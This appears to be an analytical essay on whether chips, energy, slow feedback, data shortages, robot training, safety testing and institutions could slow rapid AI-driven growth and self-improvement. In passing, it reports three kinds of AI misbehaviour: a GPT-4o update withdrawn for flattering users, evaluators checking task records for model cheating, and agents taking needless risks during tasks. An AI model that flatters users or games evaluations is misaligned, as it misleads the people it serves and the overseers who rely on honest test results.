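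Chip production may be harder to expand than the rest of the economy. In the comments on *The AI industrial explosion*, one commenter argues that advanced chip production could be the main bottleneck because it is extremely complex and slow to expand. The post's author replies that chips are only a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, so the economy could build more factories early to make up for the delays. The author concedes that grouping chips with other products in the post's calculation may hide a bottleneck. Another commenter points out that production of older types of chip might be easy to expand even if production of the most advanced ones is not.

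The author's reply is reasonable for the economy as a whole, but less so for AI research, which depends on the product that may be scarce. A product can be hard to replace even if it accounts for a small share of spending. If a robot economy doubled everything except EUV machines, it could have plenty of steel, power and buildings while AI companies still waited for their best chips.

Even a successful industrial explosion might not make AI computing grow faster at first. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the stock of AI chips already doubles in about a year, the same doubling time Binder gives for a fully automated economy. Robots would initially help chip production keep up that pace once manufacturers had no other production left to switch to AI chips. Computing would grow faster than it does now only if robots cut the doubling time well below a year.

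The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue more broadly, in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, that "weak links", the tasks that remain slow when others speed up, restrain explosive growth. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This works if most people can learn the remaining task, but most of those workers would need years of training to install lithography machines.

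Energy and materials could also slow growth. Binder thinks there are enough minerals for a much larger economy, but that cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would make the doubling time closer to two years than one. A commenter on *The industrial explosion*, the LessWrong version of Forethought's note, thinks it may greatly underestimate how long solar-powered factories need to double. If a panel takes a year to collect the energy needed to make another, an economy running only on solar power cannot double in less than about eight months, however good its robots are. Panels that take less energy to make would lower this minimum.

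People could also refuse permission to build. Binder expects regulation to slow the process but not stop it everywhere, because a country that allowed automated factories would become far richer than its neighbours. That may be right over decades, but over a few years a delay in one place could matter a great deal, because so much of the most advanced production depends on one chipmaker in Taiwan and one machine maker in the Netherlands.

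## Tests that run at the pace of the world

More chips cannot shorten the wait when an AI system has finished its work and needs to find out whether it succeeded. A model learning to write code can run its program and see the result within minutes, while a model learning to run a sales campaign may have to wait a month for customers to decide. A developer could train a million copies in parallel, each trying a different campaign, but none would produce a result before the month ended.

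The next table compares a ten-minute coding task with a thirty-day project, assuming that each round starts as soon as the last one ends.

| | Ten-minute coding task | Thirty-day project |
|---|---|---|
| First result | after 10 minutes | after 30 days |
| Serial rounds per year | 52,560 | 12 |
| Results per year, one copy | 52,560 | 12 |
| Results per year, a million copies | 53 billion | 12 million |

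Twelve million results are a lot of data, but the model gets only 12 chances a year to change its approach and see what happens. If the developer started new copies every day instead, results would arrive daily after the first month, but each would come from a month-old version of the model.

Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to do it. How long AI needs also depends on how much of that time is spent waiting. If a task takes a person thirty days, all of it work, an AI system that works 100 times faster finishes in 7.2 hours and can do the task about 1,200 times a year. If ten days are work and twenty are spent waiting for customers, the same system still needs 20.1 days and can do the task only 18 times a year.

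### One score at the end

When a long project fails, the model also has to work out why. It may have chosen the wrong customers on the first day or the wrong price on the twentieth. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, points out that a single final score doesn't show which decision mattered. Parallel copies do help here, because they can run a million campaigns in the same month, with many combinations of customers and prices.

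*KLong* (2026) reports that its tasks can take more than 12 hours, which makes it infeasible to train a model on whole tasks by reinforcement learning. Training instead starts with a short time limit that is lengthened in stages, and another model judges the unfinished work.

Developers can also reward progress before a project is finished. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) cites work in which predicting the reward early improved coding agents and made their training attempts cheaper. But an intermediate score is a proxy, so someone has to check it against finished projects, and a month-long project still takes a month.

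### Tasks with and without quick checks

Reinforcement learning works best in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where software can check the answers. It is less useful for decisions like which research to pursue next, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), because people can't define success precisely or have to wait a long time to see it. These are separate problems. Experts may disagree about how good a philosophical argument is, even though it takes only minutes to read. Whether a drug lengthens life is a clear question, but answering it takes decades. Better reasoning might produce a better judge of arguments, but researchers testing the drug would still have to wait for people to age.

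METR has begun to test AI on work in which success is hard to define. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's latest results on public models. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, Newsroom America reports. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents.

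Work that passes an automatic check can also fall short in practice. METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the code changes by recent agents that had passed automatic tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of task that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time on benchmarks and in practice. Lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times those that OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times Google's. These ratios compare different kinds of evidence, since staff choose which tasks to give an agent, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

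In AI research, agents seem weaker at judgement than at carrying out plans. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents on long research tasks, found that all the models were good at execution. They differed more in how they framed a solution and used feedback.

### Could a shortage of practice slow superintelligence?

If AI needs practice at thousands of slow tasks, getting that practice could delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by years. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, presents this argument mainly through Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher. Reed says AI research itself consists of many skills that take experience to learn, from designing experiments to running enormous computer clusters. Much of that experience exists only in people's heads, and some would have to come from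 studies that nobody has run.

Reed gives the example of recording TSMC's staff to teach AI how to make chips. Even if every employee wore a camera and explained the work aloud, he thinks training would need months of recordings and the first attempt would fail. Researchers would then need more time to learn how to use such data, and small delays like these could add up to several years. Making artificial practice tasks also requires scarce experts. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds such tasks for AI developers, told Transformer that rushing the work would "just produce slop".

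Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that AI only has to learn AI research, not every job, before progress speeds up. AI companies already do this research themselves, so when a model does badly at part of it, they can study the failure, write better examples and tests, and try again. Forethought expects the resulting AI researchers to find learning methods that need no more practice than people do.

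More efficient learning methods should be possible, since a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Learning methods also carry over between subjects better than trained skills do. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, used the same learning method to master both games. Forethought estimates that once AI has an efficient method, 1,000 people in each job could supply more than 300 years of experience by recording their work for four months.

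This again raises throughput without shortening the wait. No one would be recorded for more than four months, so the data would contain only pieces of year-long projects, with the beginnings and ends coming from different projects. AI could learn how managers start projects and how they finish them, but it would rarely see how an early decision affected the outcome. Company records might fill some of the gaps.

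Forethought expects data problems to slow an intelligence explosion, probably by less than a factor of two, but not to stop it from accelerating. In its example, progress from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI takes four months, and the next step, to superintelligence, takes one month. If a shortage of data makes each step 50 per cent longer, they take 6 and 1.5 months, so the second still takes a quarter as long as the first.

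A fixed wait has a different effect from a percentage delay. The table extends Forethought's example by two steps, each four times faster than the last, and compares its 50 per cent delay with a one-month test after every step.

| Step | No delay | Each step 50 per cent longer | One-month test after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| Second | 1 month | 1.5 months | 2 months |
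| Third | 8 days | 11 days | 1.25 months |
| Fourth | 2 days | 3 days | 1.06 months |

The month-long test hardly matters at first, but by the fourth step it takes up nearly all the time. Forethought's reply therefore works only if AI research can do without such tests or AI finds a quicker substitute. Some of the research gives fast feedback, as in the ten-minute training contests, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was the right choice.

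A commenter on Forethought's 2025 note about computing argues that a researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running goes out of date as the field advances, so AI would have to keep renewing it through new experiments. According to a reply in the same thread, if a field needs 1,000 experiments to advance one step, a human expert might take part in 10, while AI could learn from all 1,000. AI would then gain a hundred times as much experience at each step, but it would wait just as long as the expert for the experiments to finish.

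Forethought also concedes that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place, which puts it closer to Reed on this point than the title suggests.

### Robots

For most robot tasks, each attempt is short. If a robot needs two minutes to fold a shirt and shake it out again, it can make 720 attempts in a day, and 1,000 robots can make 720,000. The number of robots therefore limits this kind of learning more than the length of each attempt does. The robotics company Generalist AI reported in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation and was adding 10,000 hours a week, about as much as sixty machines would produce by recording day and night.

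Simulation reduces the need for physical robots, because one computer can run thousands of virtual robots faster than real time. In late 2025, researchers at Amazon trained humanoid robots to walk with about 15 minutes of simulation on a single graphics card, and the skill worked on physical robots. Engineers usually randomize the friction, weight and motor strength in the simulation so that the robot learns to cope with differences from the real world.

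Walking suits training in simulation because the simulator mostly has to model rigid limbs, motors and contact with the ground. Cloth, liquids and tangled cables are harder to model, so a robot trained to handle them in simulation usually needs more practice with the real things. Each correction during that practice happens in real time, though it often takes only minutes.

Long tasks are difficult even in simulation. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) made standard simulated tasks ten times longer, which makes it harder for a robot to discover which early actions lead to success. With occasional guidance from a larger, pretrained model, the robot learned much faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Such guidance reduces the number of attempts a robot needs if the larger model has already learned something useful about the task.

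Safety adds a much longer delay. Transformer contrasts AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours, with self-driving cars, which have taken decades to develop. A chess program can lose millions of games without hurting anyone, but developers have to limit what an unproven car may try. They can test the car safely in a simulator, but only in the dangerous situations that the simulator's designers or data include.

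### What developers learn after release

Some failures are too rare to find in a small trial. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A self-driving car with the same crash rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of driving 300 million miles without one, so a clean record of that length would be good evidence that the car was safer. A thousand cars averaging 20 miles an hour around the clock would need 21 months to drive that far, and 10,000 cars would need two months. To shorten the wait, a company has to put thousands of cars on public roads before it has the evidence. If it then changes the software substantially, part of the old record no longer applies.

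Other failures appear because real users differ from the test data. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the developer's validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. More computing during development would not have revealed this without data from similar hospitals.

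Releasing a model can also give feedback quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users too much. The update had done well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small share of users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. With millions of users, a common fault soon becomes obvious, but a change in people's habits after a year of use takes a year to observe, however many users there are.

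AI companies can learn much of what matters for research before releasing a model, because their own researchers use it every day. Waiting for a public release therefore delays the next round of AI research less than it delays evidence about how safe and useful the product is.

### Safety tests before release

Testing a model's abilities and risks takes both computation and human judgement. The model attempts a set of tasks, and software scores the ones with automatic checks. People design the tasks, read records of what the model did, and look for cheating or misunderstandings. They then decide what the results mean for release.

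METR (2026) expanded its test set from 170 to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. With enough chips, a model could attempt all 228 tasks at once. But people must first do the tasks to establish how difficult they are. If two experts each attempt 50 new 32-hour tasks, they do 3,200 hours of work in total. A hundred experts could share that work and finish within a week, if an evaluator could find and pay that many. Evaluators can then reuse the results for every later model, until models become too good for the tasks.

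According to Cotra, METR estimated in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of the software tasks that take an expert about 12 hours, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test set contained few very long tasks, and some of the human completion times for those were guesses. Running the same tests on more chips would do little about the shortage of long tasks.

Staffing causes delays too. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements may appear some time after a model's release, or not at all, because its capacity is limited. Its assessment of research speed at Anthropic took eleven weeks. METR notes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so a review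 of that length that began when one model was released would finish at about the time the next came out.

Evaluators also have to read the records of long tasks more closely. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, points out that an agent may finish its task while taking unnecessary risks, which an ordinary success score doesn't penalise. A small early mistake can also lead to severe harm much later. AI can help evaluators search the records, but they then have to find out how often it misses something.

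In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days would allow four successive rounds of testing if evaluators needed a week to run tests, read the results and design better ones, but it would be too short to observe a two-month project from start to finish.

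This testing window doesn't have to slow self-improvement, because a company can use a model for its own research while the government tests it. A rule would set a minimum time for the research loop only if it required tests before internal use or before the next training run.

### Delays that institutions set

A government could change a 30-day window to 10 days or 90, but no rule change would make cells grow faster. Many waits combine both kinds of delay. A customer may need a week to see whether a product works, then wait three more for the next budget meeting. AI might shorten the first week with a better test, but the customer's company would have to change how it approves spending to remove the other three.

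Kapoor and colleagues think the speed at which AI transforms society will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast AI capabilities improve. They take recursive self-improvement seriously and expect AI to keep improving quickly. They also think the bottlenecks can be eased. For slow clinical trials, they ask how regulators could change and what prevents more testing by computer. But evidence that a technology works does not by itself remove the delay, since people resist self-driving cars, which Kapoor and colleagues say are already safer than human drivers.

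Their claim is mainly about AI's effects on society. An AI company can change its own algorithms without persuading hospitals or city councils, so institutions could delay those effects for years and still do little to slow the company's research. Institutions matter more to the research when it needs something from outside the company, such as chips, power or data.

Companies may refuse to share data about their work. Forethought imagines three companies that supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches and each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, total profits rise to $9. If only two sell, the total is $5, but the third company can demand $4 of that because nobody can make the sandwich without its know-how. That is more than the $3 it would get from an equal share of the $9, so each company has a reason to hold out while the others sell.

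Forethought thinks that deals could get round this, for example by training a separate AI for each company that its competitors can't use. It guesses that AI would learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion, because companies that didn't adopt it would lose business to those that did. Courts and tax offices have no competitors, so they could take much longer.
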